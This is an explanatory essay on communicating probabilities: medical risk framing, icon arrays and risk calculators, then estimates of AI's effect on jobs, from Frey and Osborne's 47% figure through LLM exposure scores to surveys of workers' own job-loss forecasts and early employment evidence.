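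Framing also affects whether people can tell which of two treatments is better. Benda and colleagues describe an experiment by Perneger and Agoritsas in which people were better at this when given death rates than when given survival rates. Suppose 20% of patients die on one drug and 10% on another. It is easy to see that the first drug's death rate is twice as high, but the gap looks smaller when the same results are given as survival rates of 80% and 90%.

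A writer can give both death rates and survival rates instead of choosing between them. In the same experiment, people who saw both did better than people who saw only survival rates. But the version with both also included the relative reduction in deaths, so the improvement may not have come from showing the two rates together.

More information can also make understanding worse. In one experiment, people answered questions better when a picture highlighted only survivors than when it highlighted both survivors and deaths, but a follow-up found no significant difference. Overall, the medical evidence for stating both the chance that an outcome happens and the chance that it doesn't is limited, although it agrees with Joslyn's experiment with the chance of no rain.

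### Icon arrays and bar graphs

An icon array shows a risk as a grid of, say, 100 small figures, with the affected ones coloured, so readers can see every member of the reference class. By 2012 many researchers thought icon arrays had an advantage over bar graphs and pie charts, and *Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* (Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues, 2012) started from that view.

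They tested whether animation could improve the arrays. They asked 4,198 American internet users to imagine having thyroid cancer and choosing between two equally effective treatments. One caused mouth and throat problems in 16% of patients and the other in 14%. Each participant saw one of ten displays. The coloured squares were grouped at the bottom of the grid in some displays and scattered in others. Scattering them might convey that side effects occur at random. Some displays were static, while in others the squares appeared one by one, shuffled, or settled into a group.

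No animated display did better than the plain, static grid of grouped squares, and most did worse. With that grid, about 85% of people who were more comfortable with numbers chose the better treatment. About 75% of people who were less comfortable with numbers did so, whichever display they saw. Displays with scattered squares did particularly badly, probably because readers can't compare 14 squares with 16 without counting them.

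Bar graphs have done as well as icon arrays in several trials, and better in some. Ancker and colleagues describe a trial by van Weert and colleagues in which people answered questions slightly more accurately from bar charts than from icon arrays, pie charts or number lines. They did better still with a plain table of numbers. In an earlier experiment by Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, icon arrays did better than horizontal bars. Because eight such findings conflicted, Ancker and colleagues could not say which graphic best helps people find or remember a number.

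In *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph*, Scalia, Schubbe and colleagues (2021) set out to include people who struggle with numbers and graphs, since most earlier studies had not. They randomly assigned 407 people to see either an icon array or a bar graph of the five-year risks of stroke and death after three treatments for a blocked neck artery. Half of them had made at least one mistake on a short test of numbers and graphs. In the icon array group, 61% answered all three questions correctly, compared with 59% in the bar graph group. With about 200 people per group, the trial could have missed a true difference of several percentage points. When participants saw both displays side by side, most preferred the bar graph.

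*How Should We Communicate Information Regarding Birth Choices to Women?* (Bradley, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) reports a British study in which 858 parents and health professionals each saw one of seven formats, including bars, pies, words and several icon arrays. People who saw arrays of 100 human figures did slightly better than the rest, picking the larger of two risks 97.5% of the time on average, compared with 95.8% for the next best format. The team did not test whether the difference could be due to chance, and 86% of the participants had been to university.

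The number of figures seems to matter more than the choice between figures and bars. When the British participants compared risks of 2 in 100 and 4 in 100, 2% of those who saw 100 figures answered incorrectly, compared with 15% of those who saw 10. In an array of 10, a risk of 2 in 100 is a fifth of one figure, which is hard to draw and read.

A risk looks bigger when the picture leaves out the people who are unaffected, for example by showing four coloured figures on their own instead of among 96 white ones. Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for this as strong, though only half of the ten findings showed it. When the picture shows a treatment's benefit, leaving out the unaffected people also makes readers more willing to take the treatment. Relative risks have much the same effect, because they also don't show the size of the whole group.

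Even a complete icon array makes the same risk look smaller than a bar chart or a number does. The reviewers measured how big the risk seemed, not whether that impression was right, so this finding does not show which format is better. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker conclude from the whole project that no method of communicating probabilities is "best", and that the choice depends on what the communicator wants readers to be able to do.

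### Personal risk calculators

Doctors now often enter a patient's age, sex and medical history into an online calculator, which returns a percentage, such as "Your 10-year risk of a major osteoporotic fracture is 15%." The percentage is the rate for people who gave similar answers, though it looks like a fact about one person.

*Beyond Fracture Probability* (Nguyen, 2026), a review that argues for the BONEcheck calculator, recommends telling a patient, for example, that "18 out of 100 women like you" will break a bone within ten years. This wording includes the reference class and time horizon, which a bare percentage omits. Nguyen calls it a natural frequency and says such wording is consistently easier to understand than a percentage. The 2025 reviews don't support so strong a claim for a single probability, and some of Nguyen's evidence comes from problems about interpreting test results,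 where natural frequencies have their clearest advantage.

"Women like you" still refers to a group, and the calculator determines which group. FRAX, a widely used tool, takes age, sex, body mass index and seven yes-or-no risk factors, with bone density optional. The Garvan calculator also takes the patient's history of falls and number of earlier fractures. Garvan groups a woman who fell twice last year with other women who fall, while her FRAX group also includes women who never do. The two tools could therefore give her different numbers for "women like you", much as versions of the British heart-risk formula did for the same patients.

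Listing the traits would be clearer. One of Nguyen's examples is a 68-year-old woman with no earlier fracture, fairly low bone density and two falls in the past year, whose five-year risk is about 13%. A doctor could tell her, "Of 100 women your age with your bone density and two recent falls, about 13 will break a bone within five years." She would then know who is in the group and could notice what the calculator left out, such as an icy path to her front door.

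Some calculators replace the percentage with an age. They might give a 55-year-old a "heart age" of 65, meaning that their risk is typical of someone ten years older. In research by Bonner and colleagues that the 2025 reviews cover, people remembered a heart age better than a percentage after two weeks, but it made them no more likely to intend to change their habits. Nguyen reports that heart age increases worry, and finds little evidence that it changes behaviour more than an absolute risk does.

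Something other than a probability may work better. Schulberg, Ferry and colleagues (2022), in *Cardiovascular risk communication strategies in primary prevention*, reviewed 31 studies of ways to tell healthy people about their risk of heart disease. The largest changes in behaviour and risk factors followed scans of people's own hearts and arteries. Several of these studies had no comparison group. A Swedish trial of 3,175 people did have one, but it combined the picture with a phone call from a nurse, so the picture may not explain all of the effect. Still, unlike a percentage, a scan shows something already present in the patient's own body, so the patient does not have to wonder whether a group's rate applies.

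Changed behaviour is a poor test of whether people have understood a number. For single risks, Ancker and colleagues found moderate or strong evidence for only three influences on what people do or intend to do: the "1 in X" format, anecdotes, and the choice between positive and negative framing. For the effects of treatments, relative risks and pictures that show only the affected people also influence behaviour or intentions. Most of these methods work by making the same number seem larger or more vivid, and a clinic that judged its leaflets by how many patients accepted treatment would end up using these methods.

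As with rain forecasts, people who understand a medical risk can reasonably disagree about what to do. In an international study that Nguyen describes, women with or at risk of osteoporosis said how high their fracture risk would have to be before they would accept medication. The median was 10% among women who were good with numbers and 5% among women who were less good with them. If a 7% risk were clearly explained to both groups, the typical woman in the first group would decline the drug and the typical woman in the second would take it.

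## The 47% of jobs estimate and later measures of exposure to AI

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of "computerisation", meaning automation by computer-controlled equipment. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, two researchers at Oxford, began with expert opinion because nobody had records of jobs lost to artificial intelligence comparable to the patient records that a fracture calculator uses. A journal published the paper in 2017, and the estimate became one of the most widely cited figures about technology and work.

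### From 70 labels to 47% of jobs

Frey and Osborne reached the figure in five steps.

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable). An occupation got a 1 only if the group thought that existing technology, given enough data, could do all of its tasks. They labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

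2. They took nine ratings of each occupation from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. The ratings covered things that machines found difficult, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.

3. They trained a classifier, a statistical model that learns which ratings go with which label. The classifier gives each occupation a number *f* and converts it into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−f). An *f* of 0 becomes 50%, and an *f* of 2 becomes 88%.

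4. They used the classifier to score 702 occupations, which together had 138 million jobs.

5. They divided the occupations at scores of 0.3 and 0.7. Those above 0.7 had 47% of all employment, those in the middle had 19%, and those below 0.3 had 33%.

The 47% is therefore the share of US jobs in occupations that scored above 0.7, not a probability. The probabilities in this method are the 702 occupation scores, and the last step discards most of the information in them by checking only whether each is above 0.7. If every job in a country scored 0.69, the method would put 0% of jobs at high risk, compared with 100% if every job scored 0.71.

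Frey and Osborne tested the classifier a hundred times, each time training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, it scored the first higher about 89% of the time. The experts' labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but the experts could still have been wrong about what machines could do. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that only the future would settle that.

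The estimate also has no firm time horizon, only "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Frey and Osborne "make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and they leave out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer automates a job. So low US unemployment in 2026 does not refute the 47% estimate, and it is hard to think of an employment figure that would.

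Frey and Osborne gave readers some reason to treat the 47% as a forecast. They called it "jobs at risk", suggested reading the scores as a rough timeline, and wrote that most transport and logistics workers were likely to be replaced in a first wave of automation.

### Scoring workers instead of occupations

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same score, such as 98% for bookkeeping clerks and 92% for retail salespeople. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, objected that people with the same job title do different work. In American survey data, only 24% of bookkeeping clerks and 4% of retail salespeople could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact, both of which are hard to automate.

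Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They matched the American workers to Frey and Osborne's scores and estimated how the scores varied with workers' tasks, education and other characteristics. Because the survey recorded only broad occupational groups, each worker matched several scores, and an algorithm gave the most weight to the most likely ones. The team then used the resulting formula to predict a score for each worker. In the United States, 9% of workers had predicted scores of 70% or above. The average across 21 countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria.

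The 47% and 9% figures depend on the same 70 labels, so the fall does not come from a different view of the technology. Much of it comes from how individual scores are spread around the cut-off of 0.7. Suppose 100 bookkeepers share a score of 0.80, so all of them count as high-risk. If individual scoring gives 80 of them 0.65 and the other 20 stay at 0.80, the average falls only to 0.68, but the number at high risk falls from 100 to 20. Formulas like this one also tend to pull predictions towards the middle, which by itself would move some workers below 0.7. The 9% may therefore be too low, even though the objection behind it is sound.

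Arntz and colleagues warned that their figure was not a forecast of job losses either. Employers adopt new machines slowly, workers can switch to other tasks, and technology also creates jobs. But headline writers presented the lower estimates as reassurance to individual readers. The World Economic Forum ran an article about the 9% under the headline *A robot is coming for your job? Well, probably not* (2016). A later OECD report put 14% of jobs in 32 countries in the highly automatable group, and MIT Technology Review titled its article *Only 14 percent of the world has to worry about robots* (2018). That headline applied a share of jobs in 32 countries to the whole world's population, which includes children, pensioners and people in countries that the report did not cover.

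Both estimates are now out of date. Frey and Osborne expected creative and social work to remain difficult for machines for another decade or two, and they gave their high scores mostly to low-paid jobs. According to the research brief *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026), newer measures give higher scores to analytical, administrative and managerial work. Someone who looks up their occupation in the 2013 list could get nearly the opposite of current estimates.

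### What "80% of workers" counts

In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) asked a narrower question about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The team assessed whether a language model could at least halve the time a person needs for each of 19,265 O\*NET tasks, with no loss of quality. Exposure, in studies like this, is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up, not a forecast of job loss.

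Human raters and OpenAI's model GPT-4 sorted the tasks into those exposed directly, those exposed only with additional software, and those not exposed. The team's main score for an occupation is

share of tasks directly exposed + ½ × share exposed only with additional software

If 10% of an occupation's tasks are directly exposed and another 40% need additional software, the occupation scores 30%, because tasks that need additional software count half. About 80% of US workers were in occupations that scored at least 10%, and about 19% were in ones that scored at least 50%. The paper's summary describes the 80% as workers who "could have at least 10% of their work tasks affected". This simplifies slightly, because an occupation with no directly exposed tasks still scores 10% if a fifth of its tasks need additional software.

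The factor of ½ has a large effect on the results. By the human ratings, the share of workers with more than half their tasks exposed is 3% if tasks that need additional software don't count, and up to 49% if they count fully. The choice also affects which of two measures is higher. In *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), a new index gives higher average exposure than the older benchmark when only direct exposure counts, but lower exposure when the other tasks get a weight of a quarter or more.

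The practical effect can be modest for a worker at the bottom of the 80%. Suppose exactly 10% of her tasks are directly exposed and all her tasks take equally long. A language model would save her at least 5% of her working time, or two hours in a 40-hour week. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when this might happen or whether the model would help or replace her.

### How the 80% became a headline

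Euronews (2023) kept the word "could" and told readers that the researchers were not making a prediction. The headline of VICE's *OpenAI research says 80% of US workers will have jobs impacted* changed "could" to "will" and left out the figure of 10% of tasks. The article gave the full statement and explained the test of whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but its first paragraph described workers whose jobs would be partly "automated". The title of Young's *ChatGPT threatens 80 percent of US occupations, study from OpenAI concludes* went further, changing "workers" to "occupations" and a possible effect to a threat.

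In *Claims About Generative AI Replacing Jobs Are Hyperbolic and Misleading*, Omaar criticised the VICE headline and offered what the article called the real statistic. If 80% of workers have at least 10% of their tasks affected, language models might affect at least 8% of work (0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08). The arithmetic is right, but 8% is only a floor. It would be the total only if nobody in the 80% had more than the minimum share of tasks affected, and the paper's other main figure shows that many have more.

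Using both figures gives a better range. To find the lowest possible average, put the 19% of workers at exactly 50%, the next 61% at exactly 10%, and the remaining 20% at zero:

0.19 × 0.5 + 0.61 × 0.1 + 0.20 × 0 ≈ 16%

To find the highest, put each group at the top of its range:

0.19 × 1 + 0.61 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.1 ≈ 52%

The two published percentages are compatible with any average from about 16% to 52%. The paper also reports the average across occupations as 30% by the human ratings and 34% by GPT-4's. So the VICE headline made the finding sound more certain and drastic than it was, and the correction made it sound about a quarter of its real size.

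Omaar's second example is from Forbes, which announced that Goldman Sachs had predicted that AI would cause 300 million jobs to be "lost or degraded". The bank had calculated how many jobs worldwide were exposed to AI. According to the *Financial Times*, as Omaar quotes it, the bank's main scenario was that 7% of workers would lose their jobs entirely in the decade after half of employers adopted generative AI, and that most of those workers would find other work.

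Cohere, an AI company, reports in *The future of work debate has an evidence problem* (2026) that the International Monetary Fund and the European Parliament have cited the paper behind the 80% figure, and that proposals in the US Senate refer to it. In the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, a columnist notes that most of the dozens of recent studies behind headlines about AI and jobs use the same set of exposure scores. Readers who see ten studies reach the same conclusion may think that ten teams confirmed it independently, when most of the studies started from the same scores.

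### Changing the model that does the scoring

Many of those ratings came from an AI model. To test how much the choice of model matters, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave three newer models the same tasks and instructions and compared their answers with the original GPT-4 ratings. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the share of the average job's tasks that could be affected ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, and the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

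Even Yin's own summary for the public, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), gives one of these ranges, 14% to 51%, as the share of *occupations* with high exposure. The range is almost certainly the share of tasks. The research paper reports a 3.6-fold difference in average exposure, which matches 51 divided by 14, and Eloundou and colleagues had found that GPT-4 rated an average of 14% of tasks as directly exposed.

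The choice of model also changed estimates of AI's effect on employment. Yin and colleagues compared how employment changed in places with more and less exposed workforces. Counties with higher exposure had significantly worse employment when they used one model's scores, but the estimate was positive and not statistically significant when they used another's. It is safer to say that the evidence of losses disappeared, although the column describes a reversal from predicted losses to predicted gains.

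The three models used in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) also gave different levels of exposure, but their scores for occupations had correlations above 0.9, so they ranked occupations in nearly the same order. Yin, by contrast, found that the models' rankings "barely correlate". The two teams used different rating schemes, which may explain some of the conflict. If the high correlations hold more widely, researchers can trust AI ratings to show which occupations are more exposed than others, but not what percentage of jobs is exposed.

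Human ratings have problems too. Eloundou and colleagues' raters knew language models well but came from few occupations, so they were often judging work they had never done.

### From tasks to people

When a worker reads that her occupation has high exposure to AI and concludes that she will lose her job, she makes five inferences, each of which needs an assumption that the exposure score does not test.

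| Inference | Assumption |
|---|---|
| AI can speed up some tasks, so the occupation is exposed | The list of tasks covers the work, and AI can do one task without the others |
| The occupation is exposed, so her job is | Everyone with her job title does the same tasks |
| Her job is exposed, so her employer will use AI for it | AI is affordable, legal and acceptable to staff and customers |
| Her employer uses AI, so it will cut jobs | It uses the time saved to reduce staff, not to produce more |
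| Her employer cuts jobs, so she will lose hers | She is among the people it dismisses |

Eloundou and colleagues admit that the first assumption may fail. They say it is unclear whether a list of tasks can fully describe an occupation, and that ignoring each task's importance led to odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) relaxes the second assumption by scoring each job from the worker's account of their tasks, much as Arntz and colleagues did.

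The fourth inference is the hardest for an outsider to judge. Suppose AI saves ten bookkeepers 20% of their time. Their firm could do the same work with eight people, or keep all ten and take on 25% more clients. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found that demand for labour fell in tasks with higher AI exposure. Demand for a task can fall without the number of jobs falling, so they needed a model to separate the direct replacement of workers from the shift of labour to other work. Even where exposed jobs do decline, AI may not be the cause. Frank, Javadian Sabet and Simon (2026) report in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that some of the deterioration began before ChatGPT was released.

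Some invented numbers show how far a score can be from one person's risk. Take a bookkeeping clerk whose occupation scored 98% in 2013, and assume that the score is right and applies to her job. Give her employer a 50% chance of automating the work within ten years, a 40% chance of cutting staff if it does, and her a 20% chance of being dismissed if it cuts staff. Her chance of losing her job this way is

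0.98 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 ≈ 4%

If the last three numbers are 90%, 90% and 50% instead, the overall probability is about 40%. The 98% is the same in both cases, so she can learn very little from it until she has some idea of the other three, and she may know more about those than any researcher does.

### What exposure scores can predict

Exposure scores are better at showing where people use AI. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) compared Eloundou and colleagues' ratings with how people use Claude, the company's model. Tasks rated as fully exposed made up 68% of use, and tasks rated as not exposed made up 3%. In the original ratings, only about 15% of tasks were directly exposed and roughly half were not exposed, so the 2023 scores identified the kinds of work that people later brought to a chatbot.

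Some of that match reflects who uses Claude. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of conversations on the consumer version of Claude but only 3.4% of US employment. Programmers' tasks have high exposure scores, so usage data from a service popular with programmers will seem to confirm the scores. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, measured adoption without relying on chat logs and found a weaker relationship, with exposure scores explaining some, but far from all, of the differences in adoption between occupations and between tasks. In most occupations fewer than half of workers used generative AI, so a score is a poor guide to whether a particular worker does. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* also reports that several clerical occupations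 rank high on exposure but low on use.

Measures built in different ways also show some agreement. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) compares scores from a language model with an older index that links AI's abilities to the human abilities each occupation needs. The two have a correlation of 0.83 across occupations.

Exposure scores go out of date, and those from 2023 now understate what AI can do. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, the share of tasks that score at least 50 out of 100 rises from 8% to 41% between the second and fourth of four stages of AI capability. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel (2026) argues that scores should be reassessed regularly, and that models should rate tasks using evidence of what AI systems do, because those ratings match actual use better than ratings made without evidence.

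Predicting employment is harder than predicting use. Anthropic combined exposure ratings with data on Claude use and found that occupations with higher combined scores have slower projected growth through 2034 in official US forecasts. The exposure ratings alone did not show this relationship. Yin and Ogut then adjusted the combined scores to match the occupations of the whole workforce, and the difference in projected growth associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in exposure shrank from 0.70 to 0.38 percentage points. They also calculated that if a hypothetical $10 billion retraining fund were allocated using scores weighted by who uses an AI service, 39% of the money would go to occupations that workforce-weighted scores do not identify as exposed.

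## What workers expect for their own jobs

A worker may know things that exposure scores leave out, such as how short of staff her employer is. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked workers for their own forecasts, surveying about 25,100 people in the United States in six quarterly waves from December 2024 to March 2026. Respondents gave the probability, from 0 to 100%, that "you will lose your job due to generative AI" within two years. This question avoids most of the ambiguity of "47% of jobs" because it specifies the event, the cause and the time horizon, and each answer is one person's estimate about their own future.

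The average answer was 20%. People who used generative AI at work averaged 25%, and the rest averaged 18%. But the 20% comes from far fewer than 25,100 people. The first wave did not include the question, and the next four included it only for people who used generative AI at work. Only the March 2026 wave included it for non-users as well, and the interview ended early for anyone who had never heard of generative AI. If the waves were of similar size, about 4,200 people took part in that one.

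### About half the workers answered below 5%

Among people who did not use AI at work, 53% put their chance of losing their job to it below 5%. For the group's average to reach 18%, the other 47% must have averaged at least 33%:

(18 − 0.53 × 5) ÷ 0.47 ≈ 33

Answers from AI users were also lopsided, with 40% of them putting the chance below 5% and 10% putting it above 50%. Across both groups, about half of workers thought their jobs were almost certainly safe, and a minority gave answers high enough to raise the average to 20%. Hartley and colleagues write that "the average worker" sees a one-in-five chance of displacement, which makes an average of very different answers sound like what a typical worker believes.

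Some of the high answers may not be real forecasts. The question required a number, so people with no idea had to type something, and 50 is a natural choice. One person who types 50 adds as much to the average as ten people who type 5.

In a Gallup survey, 18% of US employees thought it very or somewhat likely that technology such as AI or robots would eliminate their job within five years. The figure was 15% in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Gallup's 18% is easy to confuse with the 18% for non-users, which is an average of probabilities rather than a share of people. The two surveys also asked about different causes and periods. In most waves of its workforce surveys, Gallup found that only about 3% to 4% of workers considered losing their job "very likely".

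### Job loss from all causes

Hartley and colleagues compare 20% with job loss for any reason to show that it is high, but their figures are inconsistent. In the introduction, they put workers' average expectation of losing a job for any reason at 16–18% a year. In the body, they give an average expectation of 13% for 2024, from a New York Fed survey, and an actual one-year rate of 16%, from a government survey. In the conclusion, they say that 20% slightly exceeds the actual *two-year* rate.

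That last comparison is hard to reconcile with a one-year rate of 16%. If 16% of workers lose a job each year and losses in the two years are independent, about 29% lose at least one job over two years (1 − 0.84²). The two-year rate could be below 20% only if at least three-quarters of the people who lost a job in the second year had also lost one in the first. The conclusion probably compares a two-year forecast with a one-year rate.

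A fairer comparison converts the forecast to a yearly rate. A 20% chance over two years is about 10.6% a year, compared with the 13% that workers expected from all causes in 2024. The average expected risk from AI is therefore lower than the expected risk from all causes, as it should be, but still very large for one cause.

The forecast also looks high when converted to a number of people. About 160 million people work in the United States, so 20% would be 32 million people over two years, or 1.3 million a month. James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, published by Gallup, cites official figures of 1.9 million layoffs and discharges for all reasons in March 2026. For the average forecast to come true, AI would have to cause most current layoffs or add a comparable number of new ones.

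### Other people's jobs and one's own

Other surveys seem to show that workers worry too little about themselves. Ford (2026) analysed a December 2022 Pew Research Center survey in *Substance or Spectacle?*, a bulletin from the Phoenix Center, a policy institute. Ford writes that about three in four workers expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, and about one in three expected one on themselves. The bulletin's own table shows a smaller gap, 71% against 40%, excluding people who answered "not sure". The original Pew report, *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers* (Rainie, Anderson and colleagues, 2023), found a wider gap than the table's among all adults, including those who did not work.

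More recent polls by Quinnipiac University (2026) also asked about both job opportunities and people's own jobs. In the table, the figures on job opportunities are from Quinnipiac, and those on people's own jobs are from Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?*

| Date and group | Jobs or workers in general | Own job or self |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022, all adults | 62% expect a major impact | 28% expect a major impact |
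| December 2022, workers with a definite opinion | 71% expect a major impact | 40% expect a major impact |
| April 2025 | 56% of adults expect fewer job opportunities | 21% of workers fear their job may become obsolete |
| March 2026 | 70% of adults expect fewer job opportunities | 30% of workers fear their job may become obsolete |

The 40% in the Pew survey can't be read as the share of workers who were worried, because the question was about impact, which can be good. In the same survey, 17% of working adults thought AI would hurt them more than help them, and 19% thought it would help them more than hurt them.

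Pew's newest figures cover only expectations for the country as a whole. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of adults in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more. Among adults under 30, the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 61% to 73%. The most recent comparable question about workers' own prospects dates from October 2024, when 32% of workers expected AI to leave them with fewer job opportunities in the long run and 6% expected more (Lin and Parker, 2025, *U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use*).

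These answers can be consistent, although Quinnipiac's 2025 release, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, said Americans had "conflicting views" on AI and the job market. Suppose everyone knew that AI would eliminate exactly 5% of jobs, and knew which ones. Then 100% of people would correctly expect fewer jobs, and 5% would correctly expect to lose their own.

People give different answers again when asked about small groups. Half of Americans fear that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). Someone could give different probabilities for herself, her household and her coworkers without contradicting herself. If every worker had an independent 10% chance of losing a job to AI, the chance that at least one would lose a job would be 19% in a two-worker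 household and 88% among 20 coworkers.

### A consistency test

Researchers can test personal forecasts as a group. If the forecasts are calibrated, 2% of the workers who say they have a 2% chance of losing their jobs will lose them, and the same holds for every other answer. The average forecast across all workers then equals the share who lose their jobs.

Take 100 workers, of whom 10 have an 80% chance of losing their job and 90 have a 2% chance. If each of them knows her own chance, the average forecast is

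(10 × 80% + 90 × 2%) ÷ 100 = 9.8%

About 10 of the 100 workers can be expected to lose their jobs, eight of the 10 in the first group and two of the 90 in the second. Ninety workers think they are safer than average, and all 90 are right. So workers who worry more about other people's jobs than their own are not necessarily biased. Ford uses a regression to make the same point, that this gap would appear even if workers judged their own risk perfectly, because risk differs from worker to worker.

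The test can still detect an inconsistent group. Suppose each of 100 workers reports a 5% chance of losing their own job but expects 10% of the group to lose theirs. Their personal forecasts imply five losses and their general forecasts imply ten, so at least one set is wrong, though the answers alone don't show which. The test requires asking the same people for both numbers, about the same event over the same period. The polls in the table asked about different things, and none asked for a probability.

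Passing the test does not mean each person is right. If the ten workers at high risk said 2% and ten of the safe ones said 80%, the average would still be 9.8%.

A single result can also mislead when the jobs would all be lost together or not at all. In that case, zero losses would not show that a forecast of 20% was too high. This matters for the survey average because some people who gave high numbers may have been thinking of a sudden advance in AI.

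### Job losses up to mid-2026

Few workers say they have already lost a job to AI. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers in July and August 2026, and describes it in Holy Cross Magazine's *How Many Jobs Might AI Replace?*. About 3% said they had lost a job due to AI since 2023. At a steady pace, that would be less than 2% in two years, about a tenth of the average forecast. Another 3–4% were not sure whether they had, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), and about 9% thought AI had helped them get a promotion or otherwise advance. A survey of workers may miss people who lost a job and have not found another.

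Workers may not know why they lost a job, and the wording of the question affects how many blame AI. When Gallup asked laid-off workers in early 2026 to give the main reason in their own words, 1% named AI or automation. James and Pendell caution that AI may have caused some of the "restructuring" that others mentioned. Verasight's *Few people pin job losses directly on AI* reports a 2025 survey that asked 139 people who had lost a job whether AI had "played a role", and 13% said it had. That sample is small, and it is much easier to agree that AI played a role than to name it as the main reason.

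Records of hiring and layoffs provide a check on workers' fears that doesn't depend on what the workers were told. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations with more and less exposure to AI before and after the release of ChatGPT. They found no statistically significant change in job advertisements or in moves out of work, and concluded that workers' fears "are not borne out". They also say they can rule out anything close to the displacement people fear, which seems too strong. For each ten-point rise in an occupation's predicted use of AI, their margin of error includes an increase of up to 0.37 percentage points in the share of workers who become unemployed each month. Over two years, that upper limit would mean nearly nine extra moves into unemployment for every 100 workers, while their best estimate would mean a little over three. Comparing occupations would also miss job losses that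 hit all of them equally.

One of their checks did find a decline. It used Anthropic's measure of exposure, which is based on how people use AI, and a ten-point rise in predicted use was associated with 11% fewer job advertisements. The team discounts this result because firms that are already cutting back may push their staff to use AI, so the decline could be causing the heavy use.

The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined the payroll records of millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread job loss. Total employment in the sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI. But employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed ones.

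Readers could easily misread this 19% as the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the other group, so employment in the exposed group is about 19% lower than if it had grown at the other group's rate (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Most of the gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they adjust for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll sample. But it has kept widening, from 15% in July 2025.

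The pattern is similar in France. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since the end of 2022. Contract terminations have also fallen, and total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

Employers have also overestimated how soon AI would cut jobs. In a 2025 company survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their firm's workforce within a year, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*. In the 2026 survey, only 14% reported a reduction, but 39% expected one in the following year. The earlier overestimate is a reason to discount the new forecasts, but it doesn't show that they will be wrong too.

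### Whether the right people are worried

Workers who use AI more tend to see it as a greater threat to their jobs. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, ten more hours of use a week was associated with a forecast 3.2 percentage points higher among workers in the same broad occupation and demographic group. Workers with high forecasts more often used AI for programming and technology design, while those with low forecasts more often used it for writing. The researchers suggest that workers who watch AI do a core part of their job think it could replace them, while those who use it for drafting see it as an aid.

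Ford found something similar in the 2022 data. Among workers who expected a major impact on workers generally, 59% of heavy AI users expected one on themselves, compared with 49% of light users. Ford attributes the difference to experience with the technology. But Pew ran that survey about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so the heavy users' experience was mostly with older kinds of AI.

Frequent AI users have so far been laid off less often than other workers, counting layoffs for any reason, which is the opposite of what we would expect if these fears were accurate. James and Pendell report that frequent users made up 28% of employed workers but only 22% of those laid off, and the difference remained after Gallup adjusted for age, education and industry. This does not show that using AI protects anyone, because workers who use it may be in stronger firms or have other skills that employers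 want. And because so few layoffs were attributed to AI, the comparison is of little use for predicting which workers AI will replace.

### The first forecasts come due in 2027

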